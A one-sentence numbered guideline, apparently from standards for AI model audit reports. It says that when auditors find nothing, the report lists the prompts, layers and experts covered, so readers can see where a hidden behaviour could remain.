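9. If the auditors found nothing, the report lists the prompts, layers and experts they covered, so that readers can see where a behaviour could still be hidden.
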